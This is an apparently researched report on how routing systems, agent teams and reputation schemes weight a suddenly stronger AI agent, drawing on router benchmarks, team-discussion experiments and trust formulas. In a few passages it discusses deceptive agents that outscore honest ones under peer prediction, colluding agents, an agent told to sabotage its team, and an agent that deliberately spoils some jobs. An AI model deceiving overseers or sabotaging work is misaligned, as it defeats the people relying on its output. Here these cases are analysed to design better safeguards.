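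| Relationship between agents' errors | Strong agent's score | Each weak agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.079 | 0.019 |
| Errors correlated at 0.55 | 0.089 | 0.107 |
| Weak agents always give the same answer | 0.079 | 0.632 |

When errors are independent, the strong agent scores four times as much as a weak one. At the measured correlation, it scores less than a weak one, and if the weak agents are identical, it scores an eighth as much as each of them. Peer prediction would then under-weight the strong agent even though every agent answered honestly.

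Scoring agents only against targets that run different models would remove the advantage of identical copies, but it wouldn't necessarily identify the strong agent. By Bayes' rule, if one answer makes a second more likely by some factor, the second makes the first more likely by the same factor. If the network contains only two kinds of agent, a perfect expert will therefore give both the same score. Qiu and colleagues found differences between two participants, but this was probably because their small experts were imperfect, a case the theorem doesn't cover. To identify the strong agent, a network would need at least three kinds of agent with reasonably independent errors.

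A strong agent may also know more than its answer shows. The theorem assumes that the answer contains everything the agent knows, but an agent that solves the circle puzzle may also know that the others will say 3. Suppose the expert gives 3 a probability of 0.6 before seeing any answer, 0.5 after seeing a 4, and 0.8 after seeing a 3. The strong agent would score −0.18 for the correct answer, 4, and 0.29 for the wrong answer, 3. Showing the expert the agent's reasoning might help, since the expert could learn from it why the others would go wrong. Qiu and colleagues scored full explanations, not just final answers.

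An agent has no reason to report information that has no bearing on anyone else's answer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this in their slides and suggest making the group large and diverse, so that an agent can never be sure it is the only one that knows it. They propose the same remedy for collusion, but Qiu describes both as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

Their experiments on dishonest majorities had mixed results. With four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive agents scored lower than honest ones when one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest agents scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were inconsistent when three were. A network can't rely on peer prediction to protect a lone honest agent from a deceptive majority.

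### Waiting for the truth

If the true answer will eventually become known, a network can score each agent against it instead of against its peers. Agents can state how confident they are, and a proper scoring rule rewards them most, on average, for stating their actual beliefs. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that gives an event a probability of q scores

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

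An agent that believes the probability is 90% expects to score 0.91 if it says so and 0.87 if it says 70% to stay closer to the other agents. If it believes the probability is p and reports q, a small change in q changes its expected score by 2(p − q) times that amount, so the best report is q = p. An early version of *Task Routing for Prediction Tasks*, by Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues, used the logarithmic rule, which gives a score of log(q) if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't.

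These rules don't penalize an agent for being the only one to answer correctly. If one agent gives an event a 95% chance, ten others give it 30%, and the event happens, the first scores 0.9975 and each of the others scores 0.51, so copying them would have lowered its score.

### Rewarding agents for finding someone better

A scoring rule can also reward agents for passing work to someone more capable. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues (2012) considered a forecast that travels from one participant to the next. Each updates the probability and chooses who receives it next. A market scoring rule would pay participant i the improvement it made, sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁, where s is the score of each forecast once the truth arrives. A routing scoring rule splits the credit between the participant's own forecast and a later one. In its simplest form, it pays

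(1 − α)sᵢ + αsᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ₋₁

where α is between 0 and 1. The last participant simply receives its improvement.

For example, suppose a forecast starts at 50%, a weak agent raises it to 60%, and the event happens. Under the quadratic rule with α = 0.5, the weak agent earns 0.169 if it passes the forecast to a strong agent that raises it to 95%, but 0.109 if it passes it to another weak agent that raises it to 65%. An agent that notices a colleague has been upgraded therefore has a reason to send that colleague work before it has built up a record.

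Zhang and colleagues prove that honest forecasts and routing to the best-informed remaining participant form an equilibrium if anyone can pass the forecast to anyone else. The proof assumes that everyone knows how much information each participant has, but most of the network doesn't know this after an unannounced capability jump. If participants can pass work only to certain neighbours, the best route may run through a poorly informed but well-connected agent, and finding that route can be computationally intractable. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed local rules that require agents to know only about others nearby. These rules aggregated information effectively in simulations.

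The proof also assumes that each participant adds independent evidence. Two copies of a model that is right 70% of the time might raise a forecast from 50% to 70% and then to 84%, although the second copy has no new information. Unlike peer prediction, the rule penalises this once results arrive. If the true probability is 70%, the second copy loses about 0.02 points on average, so it has a reason to leave the forecast at 70%.

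### When the truth arrives late

Long delays make these rules much worse at tracking capability. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which jumped from 60% to 95%, completes ten tasks a week and needs 42 new results for its record to overtake its rival's. That takes about four weeks if results are immediate, but about 30 weeks if each result takes six months to arrive. An operator that replaced the model every four months would have retired the upgraded version about three months before its score caught up. In the meantime, the network would have to rely on a judge or on other agents' answers, and risk the errors that waiting for outcomes was supposed to avoid.

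An early sign of success can shorten the wait. For example, a tumour may shrink within weeks when the real aim is five-year survival. But an early sign may favour the wrong agent, as clicks did in Khosravi and Huo's video recommendations.

A company that follows the plan most agents favoured won't learn how the strong agent's alternative would have done unless it also tries the alternative in some cases, which risks acting on worse advice.

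When careful investigation can establish the truth sooner, a network can investigate a random 5% of tasks and score agents only on those. Agents don't know which tasks will count, so they still have a reason to be honest on all of them. At $200 per investigation, this averages $10 per task. It also slows learning, because collecting 42 results takes about 840 tasks, or 84 weeks at ten tasks a week. Investigating every task for a few weeks after a suspected jump would be faster, if the investigators can check the strong agent's work.

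## How do today's routers and agent teams treat their strongest member?

Existing systems make both errors. Some routers send nearly everything to their smallest model, and others to their most expensive one. Teams of agents that discuss a question often dilute their best member's answer. The router studies are about routing share, while the team studies are about vote weight, since discussion can change how much an agent's opinion counts even when every agent has one formal vote.

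### Commercial routers against a random choice

A router that can tell which requests need a strong model should do better than one that picks models at random. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested this on six commercial routers. Several offer settings such as low cost or high quality, for 14 settings in all. In late August 2026, the researchers ran 800 benchmark questions through each setting, 100 from each of eight categories such as coding, mathematics and office work. They recorded which model the router chose for each question, then generated and graded that model's answer themselves.

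The baseline was a random router that picked Claude Opus 5 with a fixed probability and otherwise picked Gemini 3.7 Flash, a far cheaper model. Changing the probability made it possible to match the cost of each commercial setting. None of the 14 commercial settings beat the random router. The table shows one setting for each company.

| Router and setting | How it chooses a model | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Difference from random router |
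|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | Best recorded accuracy in the category | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 points |
| Nadir (two models) | Predicted performance and cost | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 |
| OpenRouter auto (medium) | Popularity with other users over the past week | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 |
| Azure (balanced) | Predicted performance | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 |
| Not Diamond (cost) | Predicted performance and cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 |
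| Orca (adaptive) | Online learning from results | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 |

Only Orca's gap exceeded 10 points, and only vLLM's was small enough to be due to chance. Some routers didn't yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the researchers compared those routers with a random mix of two older GPT-5.6 models. Even with this allowance, no setting beat its random router, and only five were statistically indistinguishable from it.

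Poor model choices seem to explain most of the shortfall. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so a random mix of the two would lose at most 1.6 points on average. The commercial routers spread questions over many models that were worse value. Orca used 96 models. Together, the 14 settings sent 182 of about 11,200 questions to Mistral NeMo, which Wang and colleagues ranked below every other model chosen. They also calculated that a router with perfect information about each question's difficulty would gain at most one point from having more than two models.

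The small gap between the two models also limits how much work Opus 5 should get. The random router was right 81.2% of the time at $10 per thousand questions and 81.5% of the time at $40. The extra $30 bought about three more right answers, at roughly $10 each. An operator who values a right answer at $1 should therefore send Opus 5 almost none of these questions, even though it was the most accurate model in the test.

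Two of the routers, vLLM and Orca, choose models by their past results, yet vLLM came first and Orca last. The researchers gave vLLM the results of all 26 models in their study on 2,508 training questions. *OrcaRouter* (2026) says that Orca starts from results collected offline and can then continue learning, but only from the model it chooses for each request. The researchers sent it 1,000 questions to warm up, about five for each of its 187 models, and don't report telling it which answers were right. The comparison suggests that a router needs enough results per model, but it isn't a fair one, because vLLM trained on questions from the same benchmarks as the test and doesn't try to save money.

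The six researchers work for a company, Fastino Labs, but the router they built did no better than random choice. It sent difficult questions to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study is only indirect evidence about networks of agents that learn from outcomes, because it used single questions in English, mostly with answers that are easy to check, and most of the routers don't learn from whether their choices succeeded.

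### Why the hardest questions don't go to the strongest model

The routers' choices barely depended on how hard a question was. The researchers looked at pairs of questions that differed in difficulty and went to models of different ability. In the best of the 14 settings, the harder question went to the stronger model in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for a router that ignored difficulty.

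Difficulty is hard to predict from a question's wording, but the usual way of scoring routers also gives them little reason to try. It rewards accuracy and penalises cost, so paying for a stronger model helps only when that model succeeds where the cheaper one would have failed. Under the Rasch model, with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ and difficulty d, the gain in the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(d − θ₁)) − 1/(1 + e^(d − θ₂))

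This is largest when d is halfway between the two abilities. The table gives the gain for two models that are two units apart.

| Question | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Gain from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Easy | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Middling | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| Hard | 5% | 27% | 22 |
| Very hard | 1% | 5% | 4 |

Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they moved a fifth of the questions from a weak model, gpt-oss-20b, to Opus 5. Moving the hardest fifth raised accuracy by 6.3 points less than moving the next hardest fifth. With these two models and a budget of $40 per thousand questions, even a router that knew the true difficulties and sent the hardest questions to Opus 5 did 6.4 points worse than random choice.

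The scoring also rewards a router for using the strong model where answers are short and therefore cheap. Moving the 20% of questions with the shortest answers to Opus 5 gave accuracy only 1.6 points lower than moving the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the price. Since harder questions tend to need longer answers, the scoring steers routers away from using strong models on hard questions. In five of the commercial settings, questions with longer answers tended to go to cheaper models.

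The researchers consider this a fault because they think users would want the most capable model to attempt the hardest questions, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement. If the correct routing share is the one with the best expected result for the cost, a router is right not to send an expensive model questions that the model will almost certainly fail.

That policy becomes a problem when a model suddenly becomes much more capable. If the stronger model in the table improved by three units, it would succeed on half of the very hard questions instead of 5%, but a router that never sent it such questions would have no record of the improvement.

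### Routers that always choose the smallest model

Some routers collapse, meaning they send nearly every request to one model regardless of the request's content. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, put 51,689 questions and instructions to four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. A judge model marked all 206,756 answers. The researchers labelled each request with the smallest model that earned full marks, then trained three routers to predict the labels for 12,000 general instructions.

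The smallest model was the right label for 79.3% of the instructions. All three routers learned to choose it almost every time and were right on 79.3% to 79.4% of 3,000 new instructions. The researchers counted 621 requests sent to too small a model and only one sent to too large a model. A router that received random numbers instead of information about the instructions did equally well, so the real routers had learned little beyond which label was most common.

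The training treated every wrong label as equally bad, although choosing too large a model wastes some money and choosing too small a model fails the task. On medical exam questions, the largest Gemma model was right 83.3% of the time and the smallest 42.9%. If a right answer is worth $1, the largest model adds about 40 cents of value per question, so it is worth using unless it costs over 40 cents more per question. A router that took this into account could choose the largest model for medical questions even if it couldn't predict which ones were hard.

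Giving the rarer labels more weight in training partly fixed the problem. The adjusted router correctly identified 54.8% of the instructions that needed the largest model, compared with none before. But its overall accuracy fell to 41.6% because it also sent many easy instructions to larger models than they needed.

Garg and Sagtani also blame the judge, a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. On general-knowledge questions, the largest model was 28.9 points more accurate than the smallest according to the answer key, but only 15.9 points more accurate according to the judge. A router trained on those verdicts would under-weight the largest model. On medical questions, the judge erred the other way, overstating a 40.4-point gap as 50.7 points. But these errors can't have caused the collapse in the experiment, since the routers trained only on general instructions. The imbalance in the labels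 is enough to explain the collapse.

### Routers that always choose the most expensive model

When a customer lets a router spend freely, it can make the opposite error and overuse its strongest model. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tested routers on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs from 11 models. As the budget rose, several routers sent nearly every request to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A router that knew every result beforehand and chose the cheapest of the models tied for best would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

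To find the cause, the researchers split each model's score into its average over all requests and an adjustment for each request. They then examined requests that a cheaper model would have handled just as well. A router that predicted each model's quality by regression still preferred the expensive model 97.6% of the time. With only the averages, it did so 98.6% of the time. With only the adjustments, this router and two others of different designs preferred the expensive model between 46% and 49.4% of the time, so the adjustments did not favor expensive models.

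Always choosing the smallest model and always choosing the strongest therefore seem to have the same cause, which is that the router can't tell requests apart. It then picks the model that scores best on average in training. That is usually the smallest model if training rewards finding the cheapest adequate one, and the strongest if training rewards the best answer within a budget. Whether the network under-weights or over-weights its best agent thus depends mostly on how the router's designers defined success.

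The 20% figure exaggerates the waste because it relies on hindsight. Suppose a cheap model answers 80% of requests correctly, and a strong model answers those and another 15% correctly. In hindsight, only that 15% needed the strong model. But a router that can't identify those requests in advance has to send everything to the strong model to reach 95%, and a customer with a generous budget may want that. The researchers' router, EquiRouter, uses price to decide only when it predicts that two models will do about equally well.

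Routers can learn to take price into account. *MeterRouter* (2026) trained a router for teams of agents with the open model gpt-oss-120b set at three different prices. The router made the model its first choice for 92% of questions at a tenth of the usual price, 23% at the usual price and none at ten times the usual price. As the price rose, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 68.2% and 67.1%, which suggests that the model was one of the better options.

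### How much do performance records help?

Records of earlier results can make a large difference to a router that would otherwise have to guess. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose among eight models for 2,919 coding tasks.

| Method of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sonnet sees only the task | 41.4% |
| Sonnet also sees what kind of task it is | 41.2% |
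| Sonnet also sees each model's past results on that kind of task | 47.7% |
| A lookup table picks the model with the best past results on that kind of task | 47.5% |
| The best model for each task, chosen in hindsight | 57.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the records, which covered 7,080 other tasks. Sonnet's reasoning about individual tasks added only 0.2 points to the lookup table's result. This supports outcome-based routing over routing by a capable model's general impressions, at least when the records are recent and the kinds of task stay the same.

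No router could be expected to reach 57%, because choosing in hindsight also benefits from luck. If eight models each have an independent 50% chance of completing a task, at least one will succeed 99.6% of the time, but no router could predict which.

ACRouter, the researchers' own router, checks each result and stores it in a memory of up to 20,000 entries. Before choosing a model, it looks up the ten most similar tasks. The researchers report that it came closer to the best possible choices than any other router they tested. However, it retrieves tasks by similarity, regardless of date. If an operator upgraded a model, the old version's failures could keep influencing the router until 20,000 newer results had replaced them.

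The study also found more specialisation than Wang and colleagues did. No model was best at every kind of coding task, whereas they found that a single ability score described their 26 models almost as well as a more detailed profile. The difference may come from the models compared. When a roster contains both cheap and expensive models, the large gaps in overall ability matter most. Those gaps are small among leading models, so individual strengths matter more.

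### Learning from the result of a whole job

Agents often do jobs with many steps, and the only clear result comes at the end. According to *ORACLE* (2026), a single job may involve tens or hundreds of requests to models, while most routers treat each request as a separate task with its own result. Such a router can't measure whether an early choice helped the job succeed. It might favour an agent whose individual steps look good but whose work later has to be redone.

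Routers that learn from measured outcomes usually give the whole job to one model, according to *Partial Routing* (2026). This makes it simple to assign credit, but an expensive model then does the easy steps as well as the hard ones. The router also has to choose before anyone knows how hard the job is. *SWE-Router* points out that similar descriptions of a software fault can refer to a small typing error or a problem spread over many files. It therefore lets a cheap model work for a few turns, then uses that model's progress to decide whether an expensive one should take over.

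Another solution is to train the router on the whole sequence of choices. In *RouteWeaver* (2026), the router first decides whether a question needs one model, several consultations or a team with different roles, then picks a model for each part. After the final answer, it receives one reward for correctness and another for low cost, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely.

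This rewards the result the operator wants, but it is slow to show which agent was responsible. Suppose an upgraded agent takes over entire jobs and raises their success rate from 60% to 95%. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the improvement would take about 18 jobs with each agent. If the upgraded agent handles only one step and raises the job's success rate from 60% to 62%, it would take about 9,300 jobs with each. A network could learn faster by testing the upgraded agent on that step separately.

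These routers can collapse too. In *MIRT*, Kim, Huh and colleagues report that a router for multi-agent systems collapsed when they trained all of its parts together. They also prove that a model with one ability score per option, such as the Rasch model, leads to the same choice however hard the question is. Difficulty can therefore affect a network's choice only if the network takes into account costs or different kinds of ability.

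### Teams with one expert

Agents can persuade one another in a discussion, so an agent's influence may be larger or smaller than its vote. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then decide by majority vote. Three of the problems were exercises that psychologists use to study human teams. In two of them, the agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In the third, they ranked four candidates for student president.

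One of the four agents was the expert because it received information the others lacked, such as official explanations of how useful each survival item was. In some runs, the researchers told the team which agent was the expert and instructed the team to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromise. The teams used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average error, calculated by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position.

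| Exercise | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Fire at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The teams did much worse than their expert, and telling them who the expert was helped noticeably only in the election exercise. When all four agents had the expert information, they did about as well as one expert alone, so the problem was that the teams gave the right information too little weight, not that they discussed it. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to the psychology research that Pappu and colleagues cite.

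The transcripts suggest why. In one discussion of the Moon crash, the expert explained that a heating unit should not move up the list, partly because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent agreed that the expert's points were valid, then proposed moving it up to about eighth place as a compromise.

The researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label this kind of behaviour in 30 discussions of each exercise. Teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert, with correlations of 0.55 for the Moon crash and 0.69 for the election. Teams did better when the other agents deferred to the expert and worse when the expert gave way. The fire at sea showed a similar pattern, but the results were not statistically significant. Correlations can't prove that compromise caused the errors, since an expert that argues badly might produce both. The researchers suspect that training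 models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't test this.

An automated search for better instructions reduced the average error in the Moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The improvement came from instructing the other agents to copy the expert exactly. A network designed to copy the expert could skip the discussion and use the expert's answer.

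### What the benchmark gaps measure

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on five benchmarks, with 100 problems from each. The stronger members included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal that picks a member with the right answer whenever there is one. These figures don't show how the teams compared with their best member.

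| Benchmark | Equal vote without discussion | Team not told who the expert is | Best single model | Team told | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79.0% |

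Teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored only 0.5 to 2 points below their best single model on four of the benchmarks. With 100 problems per benchmark, differences this small could be due to chance. The only large shortfall was 10.5 points, on MATH-500, where the team combined one model with 73.5% accuracy and three with accuracies between 33.5% and 59.5%.

Discussion also beat an equal vote without discussion on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it doubled the score from 14% to 28%, almost matching the best model's 29%. The strongest member apparently persuaded enough of the others to make up for having only one vote in four. Discussion usually diluted expertise less on the benchmarks than in the exercises. This may be because agents in the exercises could split the difference between two rankings, while it is harder to find a compromise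 between two answers to a mathematics problem.

Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and their shortfall from the ideal was between 3.7% and 24.2% instead of up to 41.1%. But the researchers named the expert separately for each problem, always choosing a member that had started with the right answer if there was one. A real network would have, at most, a record of which agent had done best on similar problems.

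Other research on the value of discussion is mixed. Pappu and colleagues cite *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which documents collaborations between language-model agents that fail to outperform strong individual agents, and Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who found that nearly all the gains from debate come from the vote at the end. The improvement over equal voting in the table seems to contradict the second finding, perhaps because the teams in the table combined models of very unequal ability and so had more to gain from persuasion.

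### Larger teams and saboteurs

Dilution gets worse as teams grow. Pappu and colleagues repeated the three exercises with two, four and eight agents. Larger teams fell further behind their expert in every exercise, even when they knew who the expert was. If a team averaged its members' opinions, the expert would have half the influence in a team of two and an eighth in a team of eight. An agent whose capability jumps would therefore improve a large team's answers less than a small team's, unless the team gave it more weight.

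In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in debates between open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a right answer that only a minority held. Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers.

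In a comparison of 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one, reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Agreeing too early was much more common in the failures (71% against 20%), and so was sticking to a wrong interpretation of the problem (60% against 8%). Language models did most of the labelling, though their labels matched human ones fairly well. Some of the contrast is true by definition, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct its mistakes.

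Giving agents better evidence helped much more than changing the team. On questions that required combining several facts, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Putting some agents in charge of others made groups switch back and forth between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall. A network that gives its strongest agent a senior role may therefore gain little unless the others can also check the evidence.

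The tendency to compromise makes a team ignore its expert, but it also helps the team resist sabotage, because the team gives little weight to any outlier. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking of the survival items and told it to sabotage the team. The results got only slightly worse.

The experiment shows only that teams resist a saboteur with no special standing. No agent in those teams was an expert, and nobody told the teams to trust the saboteur. If a team had learned to defer to its highest-rated agent, a saboteur in that position could do much more damage.

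### When the strongest agent is wrong

Weaker agents can also defer too much, giving up a right answer when a stronger agent is wrong. Suppose four agents answer yes-or-no questions, one with 80% accuracy and three with 70%, and their errors are independent.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always follow the strongest agent | 80.0% |
| Equal votes, with ties broken at random | 81.6% |
| Log-odds weights | 84.7% |

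Here the team should overrule its strongest agent only when the other three all disagree with it. Complete deference ignores their evidence and does worse than giving everyone an equal vote. In the earlier group of eleven, where one agent was right 99% of the time and the others 70%, complete deference lost only 0.2 points. Too much deference therefore does the most harm when the leader is only slightly ahead, and too much compromise when it is far ahead.

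Studies of agent teams cover this error much less than dilution. Pitre and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wynn and colleagues in which debate could lower accuracy because agents abandoned right answers after seeing other agents' answers. This shows that agents sometimes yield when they shouldn't, but not that they yield more readily to a stronger agent.

The experiments by Pappu and colleagues could hardly have detected too much deference to the expert. On the benchmarks, the agent named as the expert had the right answer whenever any member did, so following it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the exercises, the expert had the official information. A fairer test would name the agent with the best overall record as the expert, as a real network would, and measure how often the team kept the right answer when that agent was wrong and another member was right.

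## What do reputation systems teach about agents of unequal ability?

A router's record is private to the network that collects it, whereas a reputation score is a summary that other parties can also read. If J, the upgraded support-desk agent, looked for work at a second company, that company could see its reputation but not the first company's table of scores. Reputation covers conduct as well as skill. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, describes the aim as letting people assess both the quality of a service and the reliability of its provider before they depend on either.

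Sharing records can speed up learning. In the earlier example, an upgraded agent needed 42 new results before its discounted score overtook its rival's. Ten networks that each gave it five tasks would have 50 results between them.

However, a single score can hide the difference between skill and conduct. Suppose one agent gets 95% of jobs right when it tries but deliberately spoils one job in ten, so it succeeds 85.5% of the time. A less able but honest agent with the same success rate would have the same score, but only the honest agent is a candidate for working without checks.

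### The Beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a score for online commerce, where they hoped it would encourage people to honour contracts. The system treats an agent's success rate as unknown and describes it with a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate is given the record. With r successes and s failures, and no other information, the estimate is

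m = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m) / (r + s + 3)). An agent with 7 successes in 10 tasks gets an estimate of 67%, give or take 13 percentage points. One with 70 successes in 100 gets 70%, give or take 4.5. A plain percentage would make the two records look the same.

Suppose five agents each have 70 successes in 100 tasks, and one of them improves to a 95% success rate. After 50 more tasks each, its estimated success rate will be about 78%, and the others' will still be about 70%. The improved agent ranks first, which is enough for a router that always picks the highest score. But in a weighted vote, its vote will count 1.5 times as much as each of the others' when it should count 3.5 times as much, so any two of them could outvote it when it should take all four.

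The stated uncertainty is also misleading. It has fallen to 3.4 points, which suggests a true rate between about 71% and 85%, although the agent is now right 95% of the time. The formula assumes the success rate never changes, so it measures only the noise from a limited sample. If the system had multiplied the old counts by 0.95 before adding each result, from the first task on, the estimate would be about 89%, give or take 6.5 points, a range that includes the true rate.

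### EigenTrust

Ratings often come from other agents, some of which may be careless or dishonest. Jøsang and Ismail's system gives less weight to reports from agents with poor reputations. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, builds its whole calculation on this idea. Each agent divides 100% of its trust among the others according to its dealings with them. An agent's overall score is then

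score of j = sum over all raters i of (score of i × share of i's trust given to j)

The scores depend on one another, so the network starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. Google's original method for ranking web pages used similar mathematics, with links in place of trust.

Suppose agents A, B and C mostly work with one another. Each gives 45% of its trust to each of the other two and 5% each to D and E. D and E each divide their trust equally among the other four agents. Then E becomes far better than the rest, and one agent notices and gives E all its trust. The effect depends on which agent notices.

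| Who notices | A's score | B's and C's scores | D's score | E's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29.4% | 29.4% each | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| D | 27.4% | 27.4% each | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| A | 25.7% | 17.7% each | 9.2% | 29.7% |

E immediately ranks first if A notices, but remains far behind all three incumbents if D makes the same discovery from the same evidence. Weighting raters by standing can therefore entrench agents that already have it, even if every rater is honest. E may now also be the best judge of the others' work, but its ratings start with only 5.9% of the influence.

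EigenTrust's trust measure adds to the problem. Each rater subtracts unsatisfactory dealings from satisfactory ones and treats negative scores as zero. An incumbent with 700 good results and 300 bad ones scores 400. A newcomer with 19 good results and one bad one scores 18, so the rater trusts the incumbent about 22 times as much, despite the newcomer's higher success rate.

EigenTrust can also reserve a fraction of the total score for agents that its designers trust in advance, to stop groups of dishonest agents from raising their scores by rating one another highly. If the designers reserved 15% for A, B and C, each would keep a score of at least 5% however badly it performed. This is sensible protection against unknown agents, but the designers would have to revise the list when abilities changed.

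### Getting the first job

Workers face a similar problem when employers want experience that only employers can provide. The economist Amanda Pallais tested this on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014). She hired 952 of 3,767 applicants, chosen at random, for about ten hours of data entry and publicly rated their work. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers she had hired were more likely to find jobs and earned more than the inexperienced applicants she had not hired.

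Because Pallais chose workers at random, the job and its rating probably explain the gap, rather than prior differences in ability. Giving some workers a detailed evaluation instead of a brief one raised the earnings of those who had done well and did not hurt inexperienced workers on average.

Pallais argues that employers give too few first jobs because they pay for the trial while other employers share the benefit. Networks that share reputations would have the same problem. The 20-task test described earlier causes about four extra failures if an upgrade made no difference. If ten networks can read the result, each has an incentive to leave the test to another. Sharing reputations could therefore reduce total exploration, even though it makes each result more useful. The networks could avoid this by sharing the losses from testing, or by asking the agent's operator to do the first tasks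 free.

### When nearly everyone gets five stars

Ratings can gradually stop distinguishing between workers. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where the average rating rose from about 3.7 stars out of 5 in 2007 to more than 4.8 in 2016. Better work might explain part of the rise, but employers also gave private ratings that workers couldn't see, and these did not rise along with the public ones.

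The researchers think this happens because employers don't like to harm the people they rate. When most workers have five stars, a four-star rating hurts a worker, so employers avoid giving one. This raises the average further and makes the next four-star rating even more harmful.

When the average rating is above 4.8 out of 5, even a perfect worker's rating is less than 0.2 stars higher. Suppose an agent receives five stars for 90% of its jobs and four stars for the rest. If an upgrade raises the five-star share to 99%, its average rises only from 4.90 to 4.99. A buyer could easily overlook this change, even though the share of jobs rated below five stars has fallen from 10% to 1%. Inflated ratings may still identify very bad workers, but they give excellent ones too little weight and ordinary ones too much.

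Fear of upsetting the agent being rated doesn't affect a language model judge's scores, so this kind of inflation may be weaker among software agents. Their scores can still hit the top of the scale. Replacing the model judge can also shift every score at once, a problem that human raters don't create. The operator would need to have both judges score some of the same work before comparing old scores with new ones.

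### Five designs for language-model agents

*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts these ideas to networks of language-model agents. Agents score one another's answers, and each score has a weight proportional to e^r, where r is the rater's reputation between 0 and 1. The most trusted rater therefore counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted, which limits entrenchment much more than EigenTrust does. A good answer closes part of the gap between the agent's reputation and 1. With the published settings and typical scores of 0.9, an agent would rise from the starting reputation of 0.5 to the "trustworthy" level of 0.9 in 18 good rounds.

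Agents above that level are exempt from further reputation checks. If an operator then installed a worse model, the network might continue to trust the agent. The printed formula for poor answers is also flawed. It subtracts more reputation for a mediocre answer than for a terrible one, which is the opposite of what Lou and colleagues describe.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, a framework that borrows from ad-hoc networks, in which devices pass messages without central control. Each agent keeps its own Beta scores for the others and discounts old evidence. It also asks other agents, called witnesses, about their experiences. RAPS scores a witness's credibility separately from the quality of its work, so an agent that works poorly can still be trusted as a witness. But RAPS doesn't separate ability from honesty,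 because it counts both factual errors and misuse of tools as misbehaviour.

Two other designs use a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are hard to alter unnoticed. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent one reputation score and ten scores for skills such as navigation or language understanding. All are moving averages that give recent results more weight. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) also keeps a skill profile beside the reputation score, and adds penalties for recent suspicious behaviour and for the agent's failure rate over its whole history.

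*Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes BiRouter, a system in which each agent passes a task to the next one without a central router. The agent estimates from each candidate's description how well the candidate suits the task, then multiplies that estimate by the candidate's reputation.

| Design | What is scored | Who scores it | How old results fade | Ability and reliability kept apart? | Upward jump tested? |
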